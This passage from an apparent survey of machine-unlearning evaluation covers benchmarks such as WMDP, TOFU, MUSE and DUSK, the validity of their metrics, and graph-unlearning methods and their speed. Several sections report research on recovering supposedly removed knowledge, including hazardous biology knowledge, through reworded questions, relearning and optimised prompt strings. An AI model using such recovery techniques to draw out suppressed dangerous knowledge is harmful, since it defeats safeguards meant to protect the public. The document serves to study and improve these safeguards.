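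Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good substitute for the dangerous knowledge, using 122 sensitive biology questions that they had withheld. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a substitute for knowledge in multiple-choice form. The test does not measure whether someone could carry out an attack with the model's help, and Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to be dangerous.

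WMDP's target of 25 per cent, the score expected from chance, is a policy choice. A model that had never read the biology papers might still score higher by combining knowledge from ordinary textbooks. For a developer worried about misuse, that ability would be a reason to remove more knowledge than retraining without the papers would.

The conference version replaces CUT with RMU, which also works on the model's internal activity and is now the method that new ones are usually compared with. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reported lower WMDP scores than RMU in biology and computer security, with slightly higher MMLU scores. It used Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, two small models from 2023, so the result is little evidence of how the method would work on current large models.

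### Do the metrics themselves work?

Each benchmark came with its own code and measures, so researchers seldom tested a method on all of them. RMU was at first available only for WMDP, and NPO had different formulas on TOFU and MUSE. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software framework, *OpenUnlearning*, with nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. They also released more than 450 trained models and used them to test 12 of the measures.

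A good measure should distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in different forms, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is its AUC in separating the two groups.

A measure of forgetting should also be robust, so that its result still holds after a small change to the model. One test stores the weights with less precision, which adds no knowledge. In the other, the researchers train the unlearned model and a retrained model on the forgotten facts. Robustness to relearning is $r/u$, up to a maximum of 1, where $u$ is the increase in the unlearned model's score and $r$ is the increase in the retrained model's. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, robustness is 0.5, and the measure had probably missed knowledge that was still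 there.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to lower precision | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

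Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the preceding tokens.

These results raise doubts about MUSE, which uses ROUGE to measure recitation and knowledge and the Min-K attack to measure privacy. They apply only indirectly to TOFU's forget quality, because Dorna and colleagues tested a modified truth ratio but not the p-value that TOFU calculates from it. The tests also used one small model with a billion weights and one set of 400 questions, so the ranking of the metrics could change with another model or question set.

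Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, allowing each 27 attempts to find good settings. They ranked the methods using the procedure of an unlearning challenge at SemEval-2025, a language-processing competition. The challenge's organisers also created LUME, a benchmark with sensitive content from novels, biographies and real people. As with TOFU, researchers first train a model on LUME's texts and then try to remove some of them from the model.

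The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility.

| Model | Utility | Forgetting | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
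| IdkNLL | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, ranked first because it forgot roughly as much as the retrained model and lost no utility. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, forgot the most, but it made the forgotten answers so improbable that an attacker could easily pick them out, so its privacy score was close to zero.

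The ranking depends heavily on how the scores are combined, and Dorna and colleagues found a very different order with another procedure. The forgetting score also has no upper target, so a method that matched the retrained model in privacy and utility but forgot more would rank above it, even though all these methods are supposed to imitate the retrained model.

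## Does a good score on a text benchmark show that the knowledge is gone?

TOFU's forget quality metric compares the probabilities that an unlearned model and a retrained model give to prepared answers. It does not measure what the unlearned model writes when someone rewords a question. Other text benchmarks have similar gaps, and researchers have tested several of them.

A bad result in such a test may mean that the method hid the knowledge without removing it, or that the benchmark measures that knowledge poorly. Running the same test on the original or the retrained model as a control helps to tell which. If that model behaves as it should, the unlearning method is probably at fault.

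### High scores and recovered answers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a Llama model with three billion weights on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors. They then had it unlearn two of them, using four methods that change the weights. The team came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research publicised the results on its blog in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

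The team tested the models on the 40 questions about the two authors, which a separate language model had reworded in eight adversarial styles. Another model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. The table shows how often a reply revealed enough to count as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
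| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Even the best of these methods lowered the recovery rate by only 15 points. Some of the answers can hardly be guesses. For example, the AltPO model correctly replied that one author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

Other answers are weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model correctly gave Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, but a model never trained on facts about him could have guessed this from his name. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 73 to 84 per cent is guesswork. The judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a recovery, including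 invented jobs for an author's parents.

The high forget quality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 40 questions TOFU's test detects only large differences from the retrained model. Three of the methods also scored above 0.94 when forgetting 20 authors, but the team did not probe those models because of the cost.

TOFU's forget quality score did reveal weaknesses in two other methods, which steer the model through its prompt without changing its weights. With 20 authors to forget, they scored 0.001 and 0.006. As the forget set grew, the first method, SPUL, had hardly changed on the accuracy measure its developers used.

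*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) includes the missing control, a model trained without the forgotten questions, although its models answer questions about pictures. After the answer options were reordered, the unlearned models answered 25 per cent of the forgotten questions, compared with 6 per cent for the control. Guessing is unlikely to explain the difference, since the control could also guess.

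### Small changes to ordinary questions

An unlearned model can also fail when nobody is trying to trick it. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning in language models and found that 82 per cent test forgetting with one set of questions and retention with another. A real question may involve both kinds of material, so they combined questions from the two sets.

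One test on TOFU joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. In one example, the retrained model made up an answer to the first question and got the second right, which is how an unlearned model should behave. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, failed to detect the question about the forgotten author and let the model answer both correctly.

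Across many such pairs, models trained with either method tended to refuse the whole request, so their answers about retained authors became much worse. Models trained with gradient ascent were hardly affected, although their answers about retained authors had been worse to begin with. A benchmark with questions about only one author at a time would not reveal this advantage of gradient ascent.

For WMDP, researchers took harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the right answer in place. The term is common in the texts that RMU trains on to forget biology. The original model's accuracy generally rose, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points, nearly to the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra robustness training did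 worse than guessing in every subject tested.

The change did not make the original model fail, so RMU caused the problem. RMU seems to have trained the model to fail whenever certain words appear, whatever the question. WMDP's usual test of general knowledge had not revealed this because its questions seldom contain those words.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses by automatically generating new test questions. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to as many as 98.7 per cent of these questions, all of which the original model could answer. That figure is the worst case from a search for weak spots, so it does not mean the models had lost most of their knowledge.

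### Facts that several documents share

A model retrained without one newspaper's report of an earthquake would still learn about the earthquake from other texts, but it would miss the details that only that newspaper reported. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this situation.

One benchmark describes 120 fictional professors in five documents, using 20 facts about each professor generated by GPT-4. Sixty professors appear in every document, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The documents differ in style and include a career timeline, an interview and a list. The model has to forget the first document's exact wording and the 12 professors unique to it, but retain the facts about the 60 shared professors.

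The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all five documents and a comparison model on the other four. The scores in the table measure how much the answers to questions about the professors overlap with the correct answers. The table includes five of the nine methods tested.

| Model | Found only in the forgotten document | Shared by all documents | Found only in a retained document |
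|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

(TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages and then subtracts a task vector.)

The retrained model lost almost everything unique to the forgotten document and almost none of the shared knowledge. No unlearning method came close to either result. Most methods made the model much less likely to recite the document, so a test of recitation alone would have made them look successful.

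Part of the damage comes from the stopping rule Jeung and colleagues used. They ran each method until its score in the last column fell below 70, so every method had to lose some retained knowledge. The rule does not explain why so much of the forgotten document's content remained at that point. It also does not explain why eight of the nine methods lost proportionally more of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the retained documents.

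The results are therefore evidence against the methods. They also show a gap in benchmarks such as TOFU, where each author's facts belong to either the forget set or the retain set. A method that erases every fact in a forgotten text would lose no points there for erasing facts that also appear in other texts. The overlap in DUSK is still simpler than in real collections, where a fact may appear in two documents out of a million, and one of the two may contain an error about it.

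### Good scores without forgetting

A benchmark is flawed if a program can do well on it without unlearning anything. Thaker and colleagues wrote such a program for TOFU. It leaves the model unchanged, checks each question and answer for the full name of an author the model is supposed to forget, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. With two or ten authors to forget, the program blocked every question about them and none of the others. With 20 authors, it missed one question, which gave only the author's surname.

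The filter works because almost every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. It would fail TOFU's original test, because a retrained model makes up answers instead of giving the same refusal every time. The result therefore casts doubt mainly on studies that use TOFU's questions without a retrained model.

ECO's good results on WMDP had a similar cause. Its classifier had to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, and the testing software put a line naming the subject above each question. Many harmless subjects had "college" in their names, such as "college biology", but none of the hazardous ones did. An early version of ECO relied on this clue. Without the line, its classifier was right only 37 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

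Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. It reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 31.7 per cent, compared with 31.2 for RMU, and lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions far less than RMU did. But this result depended on training with questions of the same type. When they trained the classifier on the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning instead, it could not tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions.

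*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods on WMDP and concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success, because it doesn't measure what the model writes when it has no options to choose from.

Simple mistakes in preparing the data can also spoil a test. Khan and colleagues found that MMBench, a collection of questions about pictures, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. If a researcher splits the rows at random, about half of the forgotten questions also appear in the retain set, so a retrained model learns their answers too. With another benchmark, the model had barely learned the facts before unlearning, so its failure to answer afterwards would show little about unlearning.

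### When the test teaches the model

In a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model a little further, accuracy on the forgotten subject can jump. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Jakub Łucki and others in which RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Further training on just five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4 per cent.

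Feng and colleagues object that a test of this kind may add the information it seems to detect. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so the rise cannot come from hidden memories of those other authors. They attribute it to accidental patterns that the invented authors share. The model may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

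They make a similar objection to tests that put a specially optimised string of text in front of every question. In one such test, a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55 per cent. Choosing among four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, so the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions amount to

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

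The model chooses its tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could in principle hold the answers, but it probably doesn't, because its makers optimised it on fewer than ten questions and it would have to hold the answers to hundreds of others.

Feng and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology questions, then used this copy to optimise a string. When they put the string before the questions, the accuracy of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The string may have added knowledge or helped the model use knowledge it already had. Either way, a similar rise in a model that had undergone unlearning would not prove that the unlearning had failed.

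The result also depends on how the model has to answer. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when its most probable letter from A to D counted as its answer, but 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. In another test by the same researchers, which measures how short a text can be and still prompt the right answer, NPO reduced the model's success at choosing a letter but tended to increase its success at writing the answer. A ranking of methods based on one format may therefore not hold for another.

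Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers use several answer formats and report how much information a test could add to the model. They do not show that the unlearning methods worked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid much of this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that do not follow from them. The model still regained much of its lost accuracy, which suggests that the methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

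Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning methods look more robust when the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training than when it learned them in its main training. If so, success on TOFU or DUSK may be weak evidence that a method can remove facts a model picked up from the internet. Failure on these benchmarks is more informative, since they may be the easier case.

### What should count as unlearning?

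In a June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They would give other aims names such as suppression, editing or alignment. By this definition, TOFU and parts of MUSE can test unlearning, while WMDP and RWKU test whether a model has stopped showing certain knowledge.

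Their main argument is about skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics. If the company demands that the developer remove the data, and the model merely refuses to answer those problems, it keeps the benefit. A model retrained without the solutions would lack any skill that came only from them, so an unlearned model should lack it too. The usual questions about forgotten facts would not show whether it does.

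The opposing view is that when knowledge is dangerous or private, the model's output is what matters. A woman whose home address appears in a model's answers wants the model to stop giving it out. Retraining without the document she complained about would not help if the model also learned the address from another website. A retrained model might also make up a false address, which could send strangers to someone else's door. Retraining would not reliably remove dangerous knowledge either, because a model might work it out from ordinary textbooks.

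Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing an answer is often enough when the aim is to control what users see. They object to calling this unlearning, because readers may take the word as a promise about the training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) likewise describes a mismatch between the technical methods and policymakers' goals for them. Yoon and colleagues would also accept separate names, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if researchers supported each with the right kind of evidence.

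What the tests show depends on the aim of unlearning. For data deletion, a recovered answer matters only if a retrained model would not have given it, so the missing control in the study by Gupta and colleagues is a serious gap. For private information, even a correct guess about a real person can do harm, so the high recovery rates are worrying even without the control. For dangerous knowledge, the objection by Feng and colleagues applies only if someone needs the answers to build a string that draws them out, since that person learns nothing new from the model. Someone who can build the string from a few harmless examples can still learn something dangerous.

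The kind of access an attacker has to the model also matters. Thaker and colleagues ask researchers to state whether an attacker can only send questions or can also download and retrain the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, and update the filter when somebody finds a way around it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and try to recover whatever knowledge remains in the weights.

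## Why are graphs tested through node classification and link prediction?

A graph consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. A model learns about each node partly from the nodes linked to it, so the training examples overlap by design, whereas text documents overlap when they happen to report the same fact. Most nodes have features, which are numbers that describe them. In the Cora dataset, each node is a scientific paper, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and the features record which of 1,433 keywords a paper contains.

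The usual model for such data is a graph neural network, which works by message passing. Every node starts with its own features. In each round, the network combines the values of a node's neighbours and uses the result to update the node's own values. Fan, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGU*, write round $k$ as

$$m_u^{(k)} = f_{\text{agg}}\bigl(\{h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u)\}\bigr), \qquad h_u^{(k)} = f_{\text{up}}\bigl(h_u^{(k-1)},\, m_u^{(k)}\bigr).$$

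Here $h_u$ is the list of numbers for node $u$, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $f_{\text{agg}}$ combines the neighbours' numbers, for example by averaging them, and $f_{\text{up}}$ merges the result with the node's own numbers. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. Most networks have two or three rounds, called layers.

### Message passing on four papers

Suppose paper A cites B, B cites C and C cites D, and each paper's only feature is how often it uses the word "gene". To keep the arithmetic simple, this network has no weights. In each round, a paper's number is replaced by the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers.

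| Paper | Word count | After one round | After two rounds | Two rounds, A deleted | Two rounds, link A–B deleted | Two rounds, A's count set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 6 | – | 12 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5.33 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first round, B averages 12, 0 and 6 to get 6. In the second, part of A's count reaches C through B, although A and C do not cite each other. Deleting A therefore changes the numbers for both B and C. D is three steps from A, so nothing passes between them in two rounds.

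In a real network, A leaves a second trace, in the weights, because training fitted them to a graph that included A. Removing A from the graph immediately corrects the numbers in the table but doesn't change the weights. The method in *Unlink to Unlearn* (2024) only deletes the unwanted links from the graph and keeps the old weights. Most other methods try to correct the weights too.

Deleting a small share of the nodes in a well-connected graph can affect most of the rest. *Adaptive Graph Unlearning* (2025) reports that with a two-layer network, removing 1 per cent of the nodes affects over 70 per cent of the others in two graphs of Amazon products.

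### Three requests and three tasks

In *Certified Graph Unlearning*, Chien, Pan and Milenkovic distinguish requests to delete a node, an edge or a node's features. On a social network, a user who closes an account wants their node deleted, along with their profile and all their connections. Someone who wants to hide one friendship asks to delete an edge, which leaves both people's profiles in place. A patient might ask a hospital to delete a feature, such as one sensitive attribute, from a graph of medical records.

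Graph models have three common tasks. Node classification might predict a paper's field, and link prediction might predict whether two drugs interact. Graph classification gives one label to a whole graph. For example, it might predict whether a molecule is toxic, using a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds.

According to Fan and colleagues, researchers usually test node and feature deletion with node classification, and edge deletion with link prediction. The dataset supplies the correct answers for both tasks. Cora labels each paper with its field, so a researcher can delete some papers and check how well the model classifies the rest. Link prediction needs no labels, since the researcher can hide some real links and check whether the model can tell them from unlinked pairs. It also suits edge deletion because it tests the model on links, which are what an edge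 request removes.

Graph classification is much rarer in unlearning. Fan and colleagues know of only one method designed for it, GST. When the graphs are molecules, each one is a separate example, so deleting one is much like deleting a photograph and avoids the special difficulty of linked examples.

The usual pairings leave out some realistic cases. A bank might use node classification to find fraudulent accounts and then have to delete a transaction between two customers, which is an edge in the graph. Fan and colleagues therefore built OpenGU so that researchers can combine any of the three deletion requests with any of the three tasks. Their main results cover only three of the nine combinations: node deletion with node classification, edge deletion with link prediction, and feature deletion with graph classification.

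### The usual graphs

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Links per node | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,278 | 3.9 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 papers | 4,732 | 2.8 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 44,338 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,487 products | 119,043 | 31.8 | 745 | 8 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,381 products | 245,778 | 36.7 | 767 | 10 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 papers | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | 128 | 40 |

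The sizes come from OpenGU, and some other versions of Cora have slightly more links. In the four graphs of papers, each class is a field or topic. The Amazon graphs link products that customers bought together, and their classes are product categories.

None of these nodes represents a person who could ask for deletion. Two other graphs, CS and Physics, come closer because their nodes represent researchers, with a link between any two who have written a paper together.

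Linked nodes in all six graphs tend to belong to the same class, a tendency researchers call homophily. Some benchmarks add graphs without this tendency, such as Amazon-ratings, in which products are classed by their customer ratings.

### GraphEraser and GNNDelete

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted SISA to graphs in *Graph Unlearning*. SISA splits the data into random shards and trains a separate model on each. Splitting a graph this way would lose most of its links, because with 20 shards only about one link in 20 would have both ends in the same shard.

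Their method, GraphEraser, keeps linked nodes together. One version starts with nodes in random shards and then moves nodes to shards that contain many of their neighbours. Without a size limit, this divided Cora into shards of 2 to 113 papers. A deleted paper would then often fall in a large shard, which takes longer to retrain. GraphEraser therefore ranks all possible moves by the number of neighbours in the new shard and makes them in that order, as long as the shard has room, repeating the process up to 30 times. A second version also uses the nodes' features. To classify a node, GraphEraser combines the shard models' predictions, using weights learned from a sample of the training nodes.

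For single deletions, GraphEraser was about 4 times as fast as retraining on Cora, 3 times on Citeseer, 5 times on PubMed, 19 times on CS and 36 times on Physics. The gain was greater on larger graphs partly because they can be split into more shards, 100 for Physics and 20 for Cora. Chen and colleagues describe the result as approximate unlearning because the deleted node helped to determine the shards, which are not redrawn after the deletion.

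GNNDelete, by Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023), in *GNNDelete*, leaves the original weights alone. After each layer, it inserts a small trainable step that changes the numbers only for nodes near a deleted link. This step has two aims. The first is that the two ends $u$ and $v$ of a deleted link should look like two randomly chosen nodes $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,q}\bigl[\phi(h'_u, h'_v) - \phi(h_p, h_q)\bigr] = \delta,$$

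where $h'$ is a node's numbers after unlearning, $\phi$ combines the numbers of two nodes, and $\delta$ is close to zero. The second aim is to keep the predictions for the rest of the neighbourhood as they were. On WordNet18, a graph of relations between words, GNNDelete took less than a twelfth of the time that retraining took.

Retraining would not achieve either aim exactly. In the four-paper example, deleting A should change the numbers for B and C, so keeping them fixed would preserve some of A's influence. The two nodes joined by a deleted link also seldom resemble a random pair. Two papers on the same narrow topic may share many references, and a retrained model could reasonably predict that one cites the other. *Unlink to Unlearn* adds that GNNDelete lowers its predictions for links that should stay, a fault it calls over-forgetting.

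### Which methods lead on nodes and on links?

OpenGU includes 16 unlearning methods and 37 datasets. Of the datasets, 19 are single graphs, such as Cora, and 18 are collections of smaller graphs, such as molecules. Fan and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the nodes or links and averaged each result over ten runs. The table shows seven of the methods. The node scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the link scores are AUCs multiplied by 100.

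| Method | Nodes: Cora | Nodes: PubMed | Nodes: ogbn-arxiv | Links: Cora | Links: PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEraser | 81.1 | 84.7 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| GIF | 81.8 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 88.5 |
| IDEA | 87.7 | 80.4 | 64.2 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| GNNDelete | 74.8 | 84.8 | out of memory | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| MEGU | 82.7 | 79.7 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 57.8 |
| SGU | 89.3 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
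| D2DGN | 88.4 | 86.1 | 66.1 | 80.7 | 78.9 |

SGU and D2DGN, which train the model further with a loss designed for unlearning, mostly led on node classification, but GIF and IDEA led on link prediction. They calculate how the deletion should change the weights, much like the Newton step for linear models. GraphEraser did badly on link prediction, probably because dividing a graph into shards removes many of the links that a model needs to learn from.

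The task may not be the only reason for this change of order, because Fan and colleagues also used different networks, SGC for nodes and GraphSAGE for links. GIF's link score on Cora also varied by about 13 points between runs. Neither set of results includes a retrained model for comparison, so the scores measure how useful the models remained but not how close they came to the target.

Five of the 14 methods tested on nodes failed on ogbn-arxiv. GUIDE, GNNDelete and GUKD ran out of memory, and CGU and Projector ran out of time. On ogbn-products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, only six methods could run.

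One test of forgetting added false links between nodes of different classes to Cora, which made link prediction worse, and then had each method remove them. Link prediction improved with every method that splits the graph or calculates a change in the weights, but with only one method that relies on further training, GNNDelete.

### Is unlearning faster than retraining?

*Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?* (Jain, Kalvani and colleagues, 2026) compares node-deletion methods against retraining. It includes data preparation time, which earlier studies often left out. Its largest graph, Reddit, has about 233,000 nodes and 115 million links. The table gives total times in seconds.

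| Method | Cora | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.65 | 9.9 | 96.7 |
| MEGU | 0.61 | 20.5 | out of memory |
| GIF | 0.39 | 4.8 | out of memory |
| IDEA | 0.38 | 5.3 | out of memory |
| GNNDelete | 0.60 | out of memory | out of memory |
| GraphEraser | 22.9 | 116.0 | over 24 hours |
| GUIDE | 77.7 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Projector | 1.69 | 0.3 | out of memory |
| Cognac | 2.16 | 30.5 | 197.4 |
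| ETR | 1.65 | 10.8 | 54.9 |

On Cora, the fastest method saved about a quarter of a second compared with retraining. On Reddit, where unlearning would be more useful, only ETR was faster than retraining, by 42 seconds.

Jain and colleagues found that GraphEraser took 35 times as long as retraining on Cora, whereas Chen and colleagues had found it four times as fast as retraining. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Chen and colleagues timed single deletions, each of which affects one shard, while Jain and colleagues generally removed 10 per cent of the training nodes, enough to affect every shard. Jain and colleagues also included the time spent dividing up the graph, which was nearly half of the total.

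Projector's 0.3 seconds on ogbn-arxiv is misleading for another reason. The method works only with its own linear network, which took more than three hours to train on that graph, while an ordinary graph network took ten seconds. The long training time may also be why Projector ran out of time in OpenGU.

*Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with edge deletion. The benchmark tests 15 methods on links alone. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, retraining took only a few seconds, and many methods were no faster. One reason is that deleting links affects much of a small graph. When the team removed 5 per cent of the links at random, 85 per cent of Cora's papers and 95 per cent of PubMed's were within two steps of a deleted link.

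They therefore based their conclusions on five larger graphs: the two Amazon graphs, ogbn-arxiv, the citation graph DBLP and a graph of Flickr images. Retraining GCN, a standard graph network, on these graphs took only 9 to 46 seconds. The graphs are large enough to show which methods scale badly, but retraining on them is so quick that most companies could simply do that instead of unlearning.

The methods with mathematical guarantees were the slowest. CEU, CGU and ScaleGUN are proven to produce a model close to a retrained one, but only for linear networks. On all five graphs, all three took longer than retraining when 5 per cent of the links had to be removed. On Amazon Photo, ScaleGUN took 52 minutes and retraining took 20 seconds.

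### Accuracy is a weak test on graphs

Removing links barely changes how well a model classifies nodes. D'Angelo and colleagues retrained five types of network after removing half the links from three graphs. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Amazon Computers | Amazon Photo | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | −4.5 | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| GIN | −6.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
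| GAT | −2.7 | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| GraphSAGE | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| SGC | −2.2 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

Only one of the 15 changes exceeds five points. The nodes' features are usually enough to identify the class, since a paper's keywords indicate its field without any citations. If removing half the links makes little difference, steady accuracy after removing 5 per cent is no evidence that a method has forgotten them. GIN was less stable than the others. On Amazon Computers, it lost 17.6 points when a fifth of the links were missing but only 6.1 when half were.

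Jain and colleagues found a similar weakness in node deletion. When they removed 80 per cent of Cora's training nodes, the retrained model's accuracy fell below 20 per cent, while models unlearned with MEGU, GIF and IDEA were almost as accurate as before. The unlearned models had evidently kept much of what they learned from the deleted nodes.

A better measure is fidelity, the share of test nodes for which the unlearned and retrained models give the same answer:

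$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{v \in V_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f_{\text{unlearned}}(v) = f_{\text{retrained}}(v)\bigr].$$

On Roman-empire, a graph of word relations in an article, IDEA's model and the retrained model agreed on only 53 per cent of the nodes, so IDEA had not come close to reproducing the retrained model. Comparing accuracy alone would make IDEA look better than retraining, because its model was right 48 per cent of the time and the retrained model 41 per cent.

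Fidelity also depended on which nodes Jain and colleagues deleted. On Cora, GNNDelete scored 0.91 when they removed papers with few links and 0.69 when they removed papers with many. MEGU stayed above 0.9 in every case. Random deletion can therefore hide a method's weakness with well-connected nodes.

### Links with few alternative routes

Because accuracy revealed so little, D'Angelo and colleagues turned to attacks that try to identify the deleted links. They expected the result to depend on a link's position. If many other routes connect the same part of the graph, the network can obtain nearly the same information without the link. To measure this, they defined a score called WalkCentrality. For a link from node $i$ to node $j$ in a network with $k$ layers, it is

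$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \bigl(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat{A}^{t}\bigr)_i \,\bigl(\hat{A}^{\,k-t-1}\mathbf{1}\bigr)_j.$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ describes which nodes are linked and how strongly each influences the other in one round. The first factor is the amount of signal that reaches $i$ in $t$ rounds, and the second is the amount that can spread from $j$ in the remaining rounds. A high score means the link lies in a part of the graph that carries a lot of signal, so the link contributes only a small share of the total. In Amazon Photo, removing a low-scoring link typically changed the numbers for the two nodes it joined five times as much as removing a high-scoring one.

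The team made one forget set from the 5 per cent of links with the lowest scores and another from the 5 per cent with the highest. The attacker uses the unlearned model and the remaining graph to tell the deleted links from randomly chosen pairs of nodes that were never linked. One attack, LinkTeller, slightly changes the features of one node in a pair and measures how much the model's output for the other node changes. The table gives LinkTeller's AUC.

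| Model | DBLP, low centrality | DBLP, high centrality | ogbn-arxiv, low centrality | ogbn-arxiv, high centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.748 | 0.454 | 0.791 | 0.636 |
| Retrained | 0.749 | 0.459 | 0.771 | 0.628 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.748 | 0.472 | 0.768 | 0.619 |
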